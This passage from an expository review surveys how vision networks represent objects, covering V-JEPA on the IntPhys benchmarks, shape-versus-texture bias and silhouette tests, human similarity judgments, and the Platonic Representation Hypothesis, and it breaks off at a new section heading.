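The researchers also tested VideoMAEv2, which predicts the pixels in hidden parts of a video, whereas V-JEPA predicts their embeddings. VideoMAEv2 scored only slightly better than an untrained network. A plausible explanation is that embeddings can leave out details such as the grain of the desk and flickers of light, but a network that predicts pixels must reproduce every detail, so the position of one sheet has little effect on its total error.

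The two networks also learned from different videos, so the prediction target may not be the only cause. Bordes and colleagues later obtained 85.4% on IntPhys with Cosmos, a video generator whose compressed codes are designed for reconstructing pixels. They count it as a pixel-prediction model. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) reports similar results for a model that predicts the embeddings of a frozen network, so a network doesn't have to learn its targets as it trains. Predicting embeddings seems to help, but the Cosmos result suggests that it isn't essential.

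### IntPhys 2

Bordes and colleagues designed IntPhys 2 because V-JEPA had nearly solved the original IntPhys. Its 1,416 clips last about ten seconds each and show realistic scenes with shadows and textures. In every scene something goes out of view, behind another object or because the camera turns away, and often stays hidden longer than in earlier tests. V-JEPA 2, a successor trained on more video, scored 57.5% on the main set, compared with 87.2% on the original. Cosmos fell to 49.4%, while people scored 96.4%.

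| Principle | V-JEPA 2, fixed camera | V-JEPA 2, moving camera | People, fixed camera | People, moving camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence | 59.6 | 57.4 | 100 | 99.3 |
| Keeping shape and structure | 55.8 | 58.7 | 97.1 | 90.4 |
| Continuity | 57.7 | 75.0 | 99.0 | 94.4 |
| Solidity | 46.2 | 58.5 | 96.2 | 95.2 |

The comparison favors V-JEPA 2, which only had to choose between two matched clips, while people rated one clip at a time. Each of the model's figures is also its best result from about a dozen settings. The 75% for continuity may be partly luck, because the groups of clips are small. V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4% on a separate set of clips, on which it was tested only once.

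More recent work has trained probes to classify the clips as possible or impossible. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026), a linear probe reached 57.9% accuracy on V-JEPA 2's embeddings and 49.2% on VideoMAEv2's. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports accuracies of roughly 55% to 68% for a range of models, including video generators.

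*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports the highest score, 78.4%, for V-JEPA 2 with a more complex probe that can combine information over time. Shuffling the frames lowered this score by 23.5 points, so the order of events mattered. But the paper's scores are all consistent with a test of just 51 items, and some are far too low for a test on which guessing gives 50%, so the paper's scores are not comparable with the others. These probes also learn from labelled examples of impossible events, so their success shows that the embeddings contain relevant information, but not that the network expected something different to happen.

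*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) reports that a V-JEPA model trained on SAYCam, a collection of video from children's head cameras, also did poorly on IntPhys 2. Networks trained on far more video do poorly on that test too, so the result is weak evidence about children's experience in particular. According to *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, the SAYCam model processed only about 467,000 clips during training, while the V-JEPA 2 model examined in that paper processed 405.5 million.

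### Whether surprise measures the right thing

A higher error for the impossible clip could come from a part of the picture unrelated to the violation. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* checked this by marking where and when each violation became visible. For an early version of a V-JEPA trained on infants' video (SAYCam), the whole-clip score and the score for the marked region disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. The SAYCam network got about 80% of the continuity tests right by the whole-clip score, but only 54% by the score for the marked region. For a larger V-JEPA trained on ordinary video, scoring only the marked region raised the figure from about 68% to 73%, so the whole-clip score can also understate a model's sensitivity to the violation.

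Hristov and colleagues tested whether surprise depends on physical possibility or on the type of motion. In their clips, a ball drops towards either a solid platform or an opening, then stops at that height or falls further. Stopping is possible only on the platform, and falling further only through the opening. V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error when the ball stopped in both settings, which is correct for the opening but wrong for the platform. In a separate experiment, repeating a single frame also produced more error than the original moving video, although a still picture breaks no physical law.

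This does not account for V-JEPA's 98% on IntPhys, because a network that responded only to the type of motion would score about 50% on sets of four crossed clips. But it does mean that high surprise alone is not a reliable sign of an impossible event. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that a small video model had higher errors when objects jumped to random places than in unaltered clips, but Hristov and colleagues found that the same model's error also rose when an object merely changed colour.

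Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, examined the hidden object more directly. They made pairs of clips in which a ball moves along a strip of the picture, then continues in one clip and vanishes in the other. From the point where the clips differ, the researchers hid the strip from V-JEPA 2 but still showed it the rest of the picture. The model's predictor filled in the missing embeddings, and the researchers checked whether these were more like the clip where the ball continues or the one where it vanishes.

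In one size of V-JEPA 2, the predictions resembled the clip with the ball in 92% of scenes at first, but in none 0.27 seconds later. For a ball that had stopped before it was hidden, the average was 41% from about half a second onwards, whereas copying the last visible frame would have given 97–98%. The predictor had access to information about the hidden ball but barely used it. When a box closed over the ball, a probe on the embeddings of the box identified what was inside with at least 91% accuracy for the next 3.5 seconds. Half a second after the box closed, the same probe detected the ball in only 2% of the predictor's outputs.

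These figures depend on how much of the scene the predictor receives. When Xie and Alanwar also hid 90% of the remaining picture, as in V-JEPA 2's training, that network kept track of the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, although networks of two other sizes still lost track of it almost at once. Further training also lengthened this time, so the weakness is not inherent in predicting embeddings.

The same experiments cast doubt on what IntPhys measures. Training the predictor briefly on clips of balls in boxes raised its IntPhys score from 84.2% to 93.3%. Training on clips in which every object jumped to a random position in each frame also raised the score, to 88.7%, even though such clips contradict persistence. The researchers could not reproduce some published IntPhys scores, so comparisons are most reliable between their own networks. Those comparisons still show that a network can improve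 its IntPhys score without learning that hidden objects persist.

### Objects as whatever moves together

Permanence tests assume that the objects are already known, while another approach uses motion to find them. *Discovering and using Spelke segments* (2025) defines a Spelke object as a group of physical things that reliably move together when a force acts on them. This definition doesn't need categories, and it doesn't count a picture of a cup printed on a sheet of paper as a separate object.

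The paper's network, SpelkeNet, learns to predict how the parts of a scene might move. Finding objects with it takes three steps:

1. Estimate which regions would move if something poked them.
2. Apply many virtual pokes to those regions and predict how the rest of the scene would move each time.
3. Group the parts whose predicted movements go together across the pokes.

Using many different pokes matters when one object rests on another. Pulling a sheet may also move a cup standing on it, so a single poke could make the two look like one object. Lifting the cup would leave the sheet in place, showing that they are separate.

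The idea builds on *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (2023), which used the single-patch test that Aw and colleagues later applied to a network trained on infants' video. That paper also proposes replacing a yes-or-no grouping with a measure of how often two parts move together. Suppose a sheet on a desk is poked ten times. Two of its corners move together in seven of the pokes, and the other three pokes only curl one corner. A corner and the desk move together in just one. The two corners are still grouped because they score 0.7, while the desk is left out because it scores only 0.1 with a corner.

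### Paper folds and tears

Most of these tests count a change of shape as impossible. IntPhys has a category for such changes, and one of the four principles in IntPhys 2 is that objects keep their shape and structure. An early version of Spelke's list, from 1990, also included rigidity, the principle that objects keep their size and shape as they move. A network that learned this as a general rule would do well on the benchmarks but would wrongly treat it as impossible for a sheet of paper to go behind a book flat and come out folded.

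Some benchmarks include soft materials. Physion, from 2021, has scenes in which cloth drapes over other things, but it tests whether a model can predict if two objects will touch. A network could do that without representing the cloth as the same object after it crumples. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2026) tests video generators on a wider range of physics. Bordes and colleagues describe its benchmark as covering solid mechanics, fluids, optics, magnetism and heat, so a total score would not show how well a generator handles folding.

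The four-clip design could test folding. A hand would reach behind a screen and press on either a sheet of paper or a ceramic tile of the same size and colour, and the object would then be revealed flat or folded. Pressing may or may not fold the paper, so only the folded tile would be impossible. A network that expects every object to keep its shape would have a high error for both folded objects. One that distinguishes the materials would have a clearly higher error for the folded tile than for the folded paper. It would need to connect how paper looks with how it behaves, as well as expect objects to persist.

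Tearing is harder because it breaks the principle of cohesion and changes the number of objects. Infants also have trouble when objects break. In 2008, Cheries and colleagues let infants of 10 and 12 months watch crackers go into two containers. The infants usually crawled to the container with more, but not when they had seen a cracker break in half. For a network that groups whatever moves together, the tear itself may be simpler, since the two halves can then move apart. To draw the conclusions a person would, the network would also have to represent that both halves are paper and came from the same sheet.

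## Tests of recognition by overall shape

People can name a cat or a car from its outline alone, and monkeys have also succeeded with silhouettes. A flat sheet of paper has a less distinctive outline, which a white tile can share, but a sheet drooping over the edge of a desk has an outline that no tile could have. A network that ignores outlines and recognises paper by its smooth white surface groups objects differently from people. It may label most photographs correctly, because most paper in them is smooth and white, but still mistake a plastered wall for paper or fail to recognise a sheet printed with wood grain.

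### Pictures in which shape and texture conflict

In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another. The best known is a cat whose outline is filled with elephant skin. Networks trained on ImageNet's labels mostly named the texture, while people mostly named the shape. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a neuroscientist not involved in the study, suggested in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) that networks favor texture because far more pixels carry texture than lie on an object's boundary, and a network's first layers detect local features.

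The usual score for such pictures is shape bias, which Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, in *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations*, define as follows:

shape bias = correct shape answers / (correct shape answers + correct texture answers)

If a network's label matches the shape in 20 of these pictures, the texture in 60 and neither in another 20, its shape bias is 20/(20 + 60), or 25%.

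*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a shape bias of about 96% for adults and 90% for four-year-olds. A standard convolutional network in the 2019 experiment scored about 22%. By 2023, Google researchers reported 87% for ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights. Besides size, the training schedule can also raise the score. In the 2025 paper, networks trained on a schedule modelled on the development of human sight had more than twice the shape bias of those given ordinary high-resolution training.

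A network can have a higher shape bias without being better at recognising shapes. If a second network names the shape in 20 pictures, the texture in 5 and something else in 75, its shape bias is 80%, although it recognises no more shapes than the first.

Real results also show that similar shape-bias scores can come from very different abilities to recognise shapes. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, published in 2026, tested five leading networks on objects with substituted textures. When the pictures showed only an object's external contour, the networks were right about the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%, which gives a shape bias of 56%. People were right about the shape in 87% and the texture in 56%. The same formula would give them 61%, even though they were 52 points better at recognising shapes. This 61% is not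 a true shape bias, because the researchers told people whether to name the shape or the texture but did not tell the networks.

### Silhouettes, fragments and small crosses

A silhouette contains no competing texture, so it tests shape recognition more directly. In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a large study of this kind in the journal *iScience*. According to dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs. The altered pictures included:

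- black silhouettes with no detail inside
- isolated textures, such as fur with no visible outline
- many small copies of an object filling the picture, which kept its internal details but destroyed its overall outline

No network reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions. The networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone. Networks trained on images and text were considerably closer to human accuracy overall than ordinary image networks, but they lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue. Training with text may therefore help a network name objects without teaching it to recognize their outlines as people do.

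The reports on the study by dpa-AFX and the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color show the direction of the gap but not its size, because neither gives accuracies.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People could still name them easily, but most of the networks failed, classifying cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window screens, chain mail or nematode worms. All four are ImageNet categories, so these networks were probably choosing one label from a preset list. This experiment therefore has the same weakness as the one with the cat with elephant skin, because a network might have detected the cat and still given more weight to the crosses. The plain silhouettes are better evidence that networks have trouble with shape itself.

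Neural networks also have difficulty with broken outlines. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which 50 people and 1,038 networks had to recognize objects from 12 categories, such as bananas and shovels, using only scattered fragments of their outlines. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* reports that people remained highly accurate even when the outlines were badly broken up, while most networks were close to chance, or about 8%. The exceptions were networks trained on billions of images. Scale also narrowed the gap between networks and people in shape bias. The exceptions count against the idea that networks of these kinds cannot use outlines, though a person learns to do so from far fewer pictures.

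### Whether networks use the arrangement of parts

A network could recognise some silhouettes without representing their overall shape. For example, two pointed ears may be enough for it to answer "cat", wherever they appear. Baker and Elder (2022) tested this in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception* by rearranging animal silhouettes to disrupt the overall shape but keep the local features. They cut each silhouette in half horizontally, flipped the bottom half from left to right and rejoined the halves. This made the animals harder for people to recognise but had little effect on the networks, which had apparently relied on local pieces of the outline.

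The method cannot test symmetrical shapes, such as a flat sheet of paper seen from above, because flipping the bottom half changes nothing. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making pairs of pictures from the same 16 squares. In one arrangement the squares show a wolf, for example, and in another an elephant. An image generator produced both pictures at once, adjusting the squares until each arrangement looked like the intended animal.

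The two pictures contain identical local material, so a network can name both correctly only by using how that material is arranged. A network earns a point only if it gets both right. With nine categories, guessing would succeed on about one pair in 81, or 1.2% of the time. Ignoring texture can raise a network's shape bias but not this score.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks, whose scores ranged from almost nothing to near the human level. These three include SigLIP, which learns from captions as CLIP does:

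| Network | Training target | Accuracy on ImageNet | Both pictures right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | human labels | 76.35% | 23.61% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | matching crops | 84.1% | 61.11% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | captions | 74.96% | 77.78% |

The first and third networks are about equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but the third scores more than three times as high at using arrangement. The scores match 17, 44 and 56 correct pairs out of 72, the number of ordered pairs that nine categories can form. With so few pairs, a difference of several points between two networks could be luck, but the first network scores too far below the others for luck to explain the gap.

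DINOv2's result matters most here because it learned its embeddings without labels or captions. It needed a classifier trained on labels to name the animals, but that classifier could not have worked if the embeddings had recorded only which pieces were present. But the three networks learned from different images, which may account for some of the differences in their scores. The test pictures are paintings that a generator made from text prompts, and a training set of captioned web images probably includes more paintings than ImageNet does.

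Three methods known to increase shape bias had little or no effect on this new score. One of them replaces the textures in training pictures so that texture no longer predicts the category. This makes a network rely less on texture, but apparently doesn't train it to relate an animal's head to its legs. Across all the networks, shape bias accounted for only about 41% of the variation in the new score.

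Doshi and colleagues also found that DINOv2 combines the parts in its middle blocks. They restricted self-attention in one block at a time, so that each patch could draw only on patches one or two steps away. In the middle blocks, this sharply reduced the score. Letting patches draw only on more distant ones hardly changed it. The network therefore uses long-range connections to recognise these animals. BagNet, a network that never combines information beyond small areas, scored near chance, so the seams between the squares did not reveal the answer.

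These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Kato and colleagues, who found that every network did worse than people on silhouettes. The rearranged pictures still contain painted detail inside the outline. A network could be good at relating visible parts to one another but poor at recognising an object from its outline alone.

### Lacking a concept and failing to apply it

A person who knows cats well might not recognise one in a thermal image, but a little practice would fix this, so the failure wouldn't show that the person lacks a concept of a cat. Similarly, a network that fails on silhouettes may have a representation of cats that black shapes don't activate. Or it may have learned only that certain kinds of fur, eyes and ears go with the label "cat".

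Wrong answers alone can't distinguish these possibilities. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that pictures with conflicting cues show which cue dominates the final answer, but that earlier layers may still encode shape even when it doesn't determine that answer. For example, *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) separates a network's representation into one part for content and another for style. The researchers used each part to search for the line drawing that matched a bear's silhouette. Searches using the content part found the right drawing much more often than searches using the style part, and also did better when any bear counted as a match.

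So at least some networks retain information about shape, but this is far from showing that they have the concept of a bear. A silhouette and an edge map of the same photograph have the same outline, so matching them requires no knowledge of bears. A network can pass even the looser test by finding the same bear.

Retraining gives better evidence because it can give networks the practice they lacked. In *Local Features and Global Shape Information in Object Classification*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2020) retrained three convolutional networks to tell circles from squares, then showed them squares made of small curves and circles made of small corners. The networks classified these shapes by the small pieces. When the researchers changed the training so that the pieces no longer gave the answer, the networks' answers matched the overall shape more often, but further tests showed that the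 networks were still insensitive to how the pieces were arranged. A lack of practice apparently does not fully explain why these older networks failed.

*Efficient task generalization and humanlike face perception* (Lee, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for faces. Networks fine-tuned on photographs of faces were almost useless at a new task that depended only on the geometry of a face, while networks fine-tuned on faces without texture easily handled textured ones. The second group's success shows that the networks could learn facial geometry, so the first group's failure suggests that training on photographs had not taught them geometry in a form they could reuse.

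Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, attributes the bias towards texture to architecture instead. He argues that convolutional networks that process an image in a single forward pass will keep this bias whatever their training data, and that only new designs can combine information across the whole picture. Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* describes work that casts doubt on the strongest version of this claim. Researchers successfully fine-tuned such networks to pick out contours without adding any feedback connections. Networks in which each layer took in a somewhat larger area than the one before did much better than those that took in only small areas until a few final layers. Kayyam's account makes this result hard to explain, although following a contour is only a step towards recognising what it encloses.

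A more decisive test would change only how the network gets from the picture to the concept. Suppose a probe trained on photographs can recognise cats from a network's later embeddings but misses their silhouettes. A researcher would freeze the later layers and the probe, then retrain the first few layers on silhouettes of things other than cats, such as cars, chairs and butterflies, until each silhouette produced nearly the same embedding as the photograph it came from. The researcher would then test the probe on silhouettes of cats and of other animals left out of the training, to check that it was not calling every unfamiliar animal a cat.

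If the probe succeeded, the network must already have connected the shape of a cat with its other representations of cats. The retrained layers could not have supplied that connection, because they were retrained only on cars, chairs and butterflies. As a control, the same procedure should fail on BagNet, which cannot represent overall shape.

Failure would be harder to interpret, because the retraining might have been inadequate. The researcher could then add cat silhouettes to the training data a few at a time. If three or four were enough, the network already had most of the concept. If it needed as many as a network with random weights, it had probably never represented the shape of a cat.

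For paper, the silhouette would have to be one that reveals the material, such as a sheet drooping over the edge of a desk.

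## Comparing models with human similarity judgments and brain recordings

People find some things more alike than others, and these judgments show how they group things even when nobody asks for a name. Most people would find a sheet of paper more like an envelope than like a dog. Representational alignment is the degree to which a model's similarities between things agree with those of people, brains or other models. If a network's alignment with people is high, it may have arranged its embeddings by something like human categories.

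### The odd-one-out task

Researchers collect similarity judgments by showing people three pictures and asking which one differs most from the other two. For a sheet of paper, an envelope and a dog, nearly everyone would presumably choose the dog. The pictures usually come from THINGS, a database of 1,854 kinds of object with everyday English names. More than 12,000 people have given about 4.7 million answers.

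Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) note in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* that people often disagree about which of three objects is the odd one out. Any of a knife, a table and a candelabra could be the odd one out, for example. Earlier researchers had calculated from 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets that even a perfect predictor would match only about 67% of individual answers, compared with 33% for guessing.

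A network's embeddings yield an answer without any training on the task. The usual measure of how similar two embeddings x and y are is

cosine similarity = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x·y multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the products, and ‖x‖ is the length of x, the square root of x·x. Suppose that each embedding has only three numbers, and that the envelope is brown and the dog is white:

| Picture | Whiteness | Stationery | Animal |
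|---|---|---|---|
| Sheet of paper | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Envelope | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The similarity is 0.90 between paper and dog, 0.32 between paper and envelope, and 0 between envelope and dog. Paper and dog are the closest pair, so the network's odd one out is the envelope, which differs from people's choice.

Researchers can also summarise the human answers as a short list of numbers for each object. The fitting works roughly as follows:

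1. Give every object a list of random numbers, none of them negative.
2. For each triplet, calculate a similarity s for each pair by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products.
3. Calculate the probability that people will leave out the dog as e^s(paper, envelope) divided by the sum of e^s for all three pairs.
4. Adjust the numbers to make people's actual answers as probable as possible, with a penalty that pushes most of them towards zero.
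5. Look at the objects with the highest values in each position, or dimension, and describe what they share.

If the values are (2, 0) for paper, (1.5, 0) for the envelope and (0, 2) for the dog, the similarity is 3 between paper and the envelope and 0 for the other two pairs. The predicted probability that someone chooses the dog as the odd one out is then e³/(e³ + 1 + 1), or about 91%. Since no value is negative, each dimension can be read as how much of some property an object has, which makes the dimension easier to describe. The version fitted to 4.7 million answers has 66 dimensions. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that a similar model matched about 64% of answers, close to the limit of 67%. But such a model only describes how people judged these particular objects and cannot process a new picture.

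### What predicts agreement with people

Networks that are better at naming objects are not necessarily better at matching human similarity judgments. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared a wide range of networks and found a correlation of only 0.099 between accuracy on ImageNet and agreement with people. Size and architecture also made little difference, but the training data and training target mattered much more. Networks trained on captions, or on larger and more varied sets of labelled photographs than ImageNet, agreed with people substantially better than those trained on ImageNet alone.

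The training objective also mattered among self-supervised networks. Two that learned by guessing how a picture had been rotated or its pieces rearranged did much worse than networks that learned to match different views of one photograph. Among the networks that matched views, SimCLR and MoCo-v2, which also learned to keep different photographs apart, did better than several that did not.

Muttenthaler and colleagues then used some of the human answers to train a linear transformation of each network's embeddings. Such a transformation can stretch, shrink or mix the numbers in an embedding but cannot add information. In the example above, multiplying whiteness by 0.1 raises the similarity between paper and envelope to 0.96 and lowers that between paper and dog to 0.08, so the answer changes to the dog. In the experiment, the transformation substantially improved agreement with people on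 pictures it had not been trained on. It also improved agreement with two other sets of judgments, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity.

Much of the disagreement was therefore about how much each property should count. The networks already contained information that people use, but gave a lot of weight to other things. However, finding the right weights required human answers, so the result does not show that a network would learn them from pixels alone. The networks also represented some human dimensions better than others. Food and animals were easy to recover, while sports equipment and things associated with royalty were not, probably because the items in those two groups share a role rather than an appearance.

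In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Muttenthaler and another group retrained whole models on human similarity judgments at several levels of category. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, examined nine models retrained in this way. The models generally predicted human judgments better than before, and they also predicted the activity of macaque neurons better. The retraining used no monkey recordings, so it apparently did more than teach the models to imitate people's answers on one task.

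### Training on eight broad classes

Human judgments are not the only way to raise agreement. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, trained hundreds of networks to sort ImageNet's photographs into between 2 and 64 classes instead of the usual 1,000. They made the classes without asking anyone to sort the pictures:

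1. Run all the photographs through an existing network, such as CLIP, and store the embeddings.
2. Find the direction in which the embeddings vary most and divide the photographs at the median, so that half fall on each side.
3. Repeat this for the directions with the next most variation. Three such splits give 2³, or eight, classes.
4. Train a new network, starting from random weights, to assign each photograph to its class.

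A label from eight classes carries at most 3 bits of information, compared with about 10 bits for a label from 1,000 classes. Each of the eight classes holds around 160,000 photographs on average, so sheets of paper may share a class with envelopes, plates and many other objects.

Mehta and Bonner measured agreement with people by ranking pairs of objects from most to least similar, once by a network's embeddings and once by the 66 dimensions fitted to human answers, and correlating the two rankings. The network trained on eight CLIP-derived classes matched human judgments more closely than any other network they tested, including CLIP itself and DINOv3. It was a closer match than the 1,000-class network for 82% of the objects. Even networks trained with such classes on about 10,000 photographs, roughly 1% of ImageNet, matched human judgments more closely than the 1,000-class network trained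 on all of it.

The measure partly explains this success, because it gives a lot of weight to broad divisions. Among 100 animals and 100 manufactured things, 10,000 of the 19,900 possible pairs combine an animal with a manufactured thing. A network could therefore score well by keeping the two groups far apart, even if it hardly distinguished paper from an envelope. The result for individual objects does not rule this out, since each object's score also includes its similarity to objects of quite different kinds. Mehta and Bonner accept that recognising narrower categories requires further learning.

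Human categories also played some part in the training, because the networks that supplied the classes had learned from human descriptions and labels. CLIP learned from captions, and AlexNet learned from ImageNet's labels. When Mehta and Bonner instead split the photographs by their raw pixels, the classes reflected brightness and contrast, and the resulting networks matched brain recordings less well than an untrained network did. The match therefore depends on which eight classes a network is trained on.

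Classes derived from DINOv3, which was trained without labels or captions, led to a similar general pattern, though DINOv3's training data included ImageNet's own images. This suggests that broad divisions close to the human ones are already prominent in what a self-supervised network learns from photographs, and that training on those divisions alone makes them more prominent. A network trained on eight classes defined by hand, which combined three distinctions (natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor), also agreed with people better than the 1,000-class network.

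Mehta and Bonner leave open where a brain would get such distinctions. They mention feedback from other brain regions and evidence that the visual cortex of two-month-old infants already represents several broad categories. The infant evidence could reflect innate structure or two months of visual experience.

Human-like structure may also come from having to learn new categories quickly. In *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) took embeddings from four frozen networks and trained a second network on thousands of small tasks. In each task, the second network received a short sequence of pictures and had to infer a hidden rule, such as whether the picture showed a small animal, from feedback. It learned a linear transformation of the embeddings at its input. For all four frozen networks, including DINOv3 and a masked autoencoder,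 the transformed embeddings predicted people's odd-one-out choices better than the original embeddings did. A network that learned the same tasks without having to infer the rule each time usually did worse.

This experiment used no human judgments, but the rules came from a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP, so captions influenced them. Rules based on textures and parts of objects worked less well. Like the linear transformations of Muttenthaler and colleagues, the experiment shows that embeddings learned from pixels alone contain much of the information behind human judgments, and that something other than the pixels made this information more prominent.

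### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

If networks trained in very different ways represent the same things as similar, those similarities might come from the world itself. In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It is close to Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, but it concerns whole sets of similarities instead of individual concepts.

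One part of their argument is that a network that has to do many different tasks has fewer representations to choose from, since few will suit them all, and that a larger network is more likely to find one. Another part is mathematical. It concerns networks that learn which observations tend to occur together. Under idealised conditions, the similarity that such a network learns between two things a and b is, up to a constant,

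log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Pointwise mutual information compares how often two objects occur together with how often they would by chance. Suppose paper appears in 5% of scenes, desks in 10%, and both in 2%. By chance, they would appear together in 0.5% of scenes, so the ratio is 4 and its natural logarithm is about 1.4. These frequencies are facts about the world, so a network trained on photographs and another trained on descriptions should learn the same similarities.

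The conditions are strict because each kind of data has to preserve everything about the scene. A caption usually leaves out the creases in a sheet of paper, and a photograph leaves out whatever is written on the back. Even complete convergence could produce groupings that differ from the ones people use. A similarity measure based on which things occur together would put paper close to desks, while people sorting things by kind would put it with envelopes. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite an experiment on 11 networks in which things from the same context, such as bicycles and helmets, had more similar embeddings than unrelated things.

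To test the hypothesis, Huh and his colleagues mainly measured how many nearest neighbours two models share. They took 1,024 captioned images and found each image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. If three of the ten are the same items, the overlap is 0.3. The average overlap was higher for more capable language models, but the best scores were only around 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance overlap would be about 0.01. Huh and his colleagues left open whether 0.16 should count as strong alignment.

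### What survives correction for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of the apparent convergence comes from the measurements. Several popular measures compare all the similarities in two models at once. These measures give unrelated models a score well above zero when embeddings contain many numbers relative to the number of items, and larger models usually have longer embeddings. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. With this method, there are 144 chances of a coincidental match between two 12-layer models and 1,600 between two 40-layer models.

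Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling. They randomly reassigned the captions to the images, repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers, and did this many times. The score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed becomes the threshold τ, and the corrected score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the observed score is below τ

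An observed score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 gives an adjusted score of 0.125. A larger model that scores 0.40 only because its threshold is 0.314 has the same adjusted score, so the apparent improvement disappears.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its alignment with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when alignment was calculated with a standard measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 when it was calculated from overlap between nearest neighbours. The models agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart those neighbours were. The researchers therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on these neighbour relations.

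Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute the disagreement to different standards of agreement, which they rank from weak to strong. They argue that the Platonic hypothesis claims the strongest kind of agreement, while its evidence comes from neighbour overlap, which is near the weak end. This criticism seems fair, because two models can agree on which items are closest to each other and still arrange everything else differently.

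Shared neighbourhoods would still matter for concepts, because if photographs of paper are closest to other photographs of paper in most capable models, a simple classifier could find the group from a few examples. But neighbour overlap does not show whether the nearest neighbours of a photograph of paper on a desk are photographs of other paper or just of other desks.

### Dimensions that many models share

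Mahner and colleagues looked at what the shared part contains. For each of 162 vision models, they calculated the similarity between every pair of 22,248 pictures (12 for each kind of object in THINGS), then found 50 non-negative dimensions that approximately reproduced those similarities. This resembles the method for human answers, but uses the model's similarities instead of people's choices.

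They next paired each dimension of one model with a dimension of every other model and measured to what extent the same pictures scored highly on both. The average, corrected for chance by shuffling, is the dimension's universality. A dimension that every model shared exactly would score 1. The highest score among 8,100 dimensions was 0.54. Repeating the procedure on a single model typically gave 0.84, so 0.54 is about 64% of what one could expect at best.

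Online workers judged what the 64 highest-scoring pictures for each of 1,059 dimensions had in common. They could recognise no pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% reflected a kind of object, either alone or together with appearance. Object category accounted for about 78% of the variation within the most universal tenth of dimensions, compared with 29% in the least universal tenth. So pictures of the same kind of object, such as paper, tend to have similar values on dimensions common to many models, while dimensions peculiar to one model vary more with things like texture, colour and viewpoint.

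These comparisons are some of the best evidence that networks converge on human-like categories, and they depend less on which features researchers choose to display. But model-specific dimensions contributed just as much to a model's similarities as universal ones, so shared categories are only part of what these networks learn.

Neither a model's size nor its accuracy on ImageNet predicted how universal its dimensions were. Architecture had no significant effect, and neither did training on the larger version of ImageNet instead of the standard one. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice explains why models share dimensions. The evidence is convincing for size, which they could compare across all 162 models, but weaker for the training target. The target clearly mattered among 25 networks with the same architecture and data, where classifying objects or scenes led to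 the most universal dimensions and removing noise from pictures led to the least universal. Training with captions made no significant difference, but that comparison involved only nine models.

Shared human labels could account for some of the convergence, since at least 64 of the 162 models had learned to sort photographs into ImageNet's categories. Training data can also matter in extreme cases. In a separate test of four models, one trained only on faces had about half the universality of those trained on varied objects. People built every model in the study for tasks they care about, so networks designed for other purposes may have less in common.

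Models with more universal dimensions agreed better with human odd-one-out choices, with a correlation of 0.76. Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions matched 42% of human choices and the other half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. The difference between the halves is reliable but small. Retraining the models on human judgments, as in the 2025 *Nature* paper, tended to make them more like one another, raising universality in eight of the nine.

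### Predicting neurons from networks

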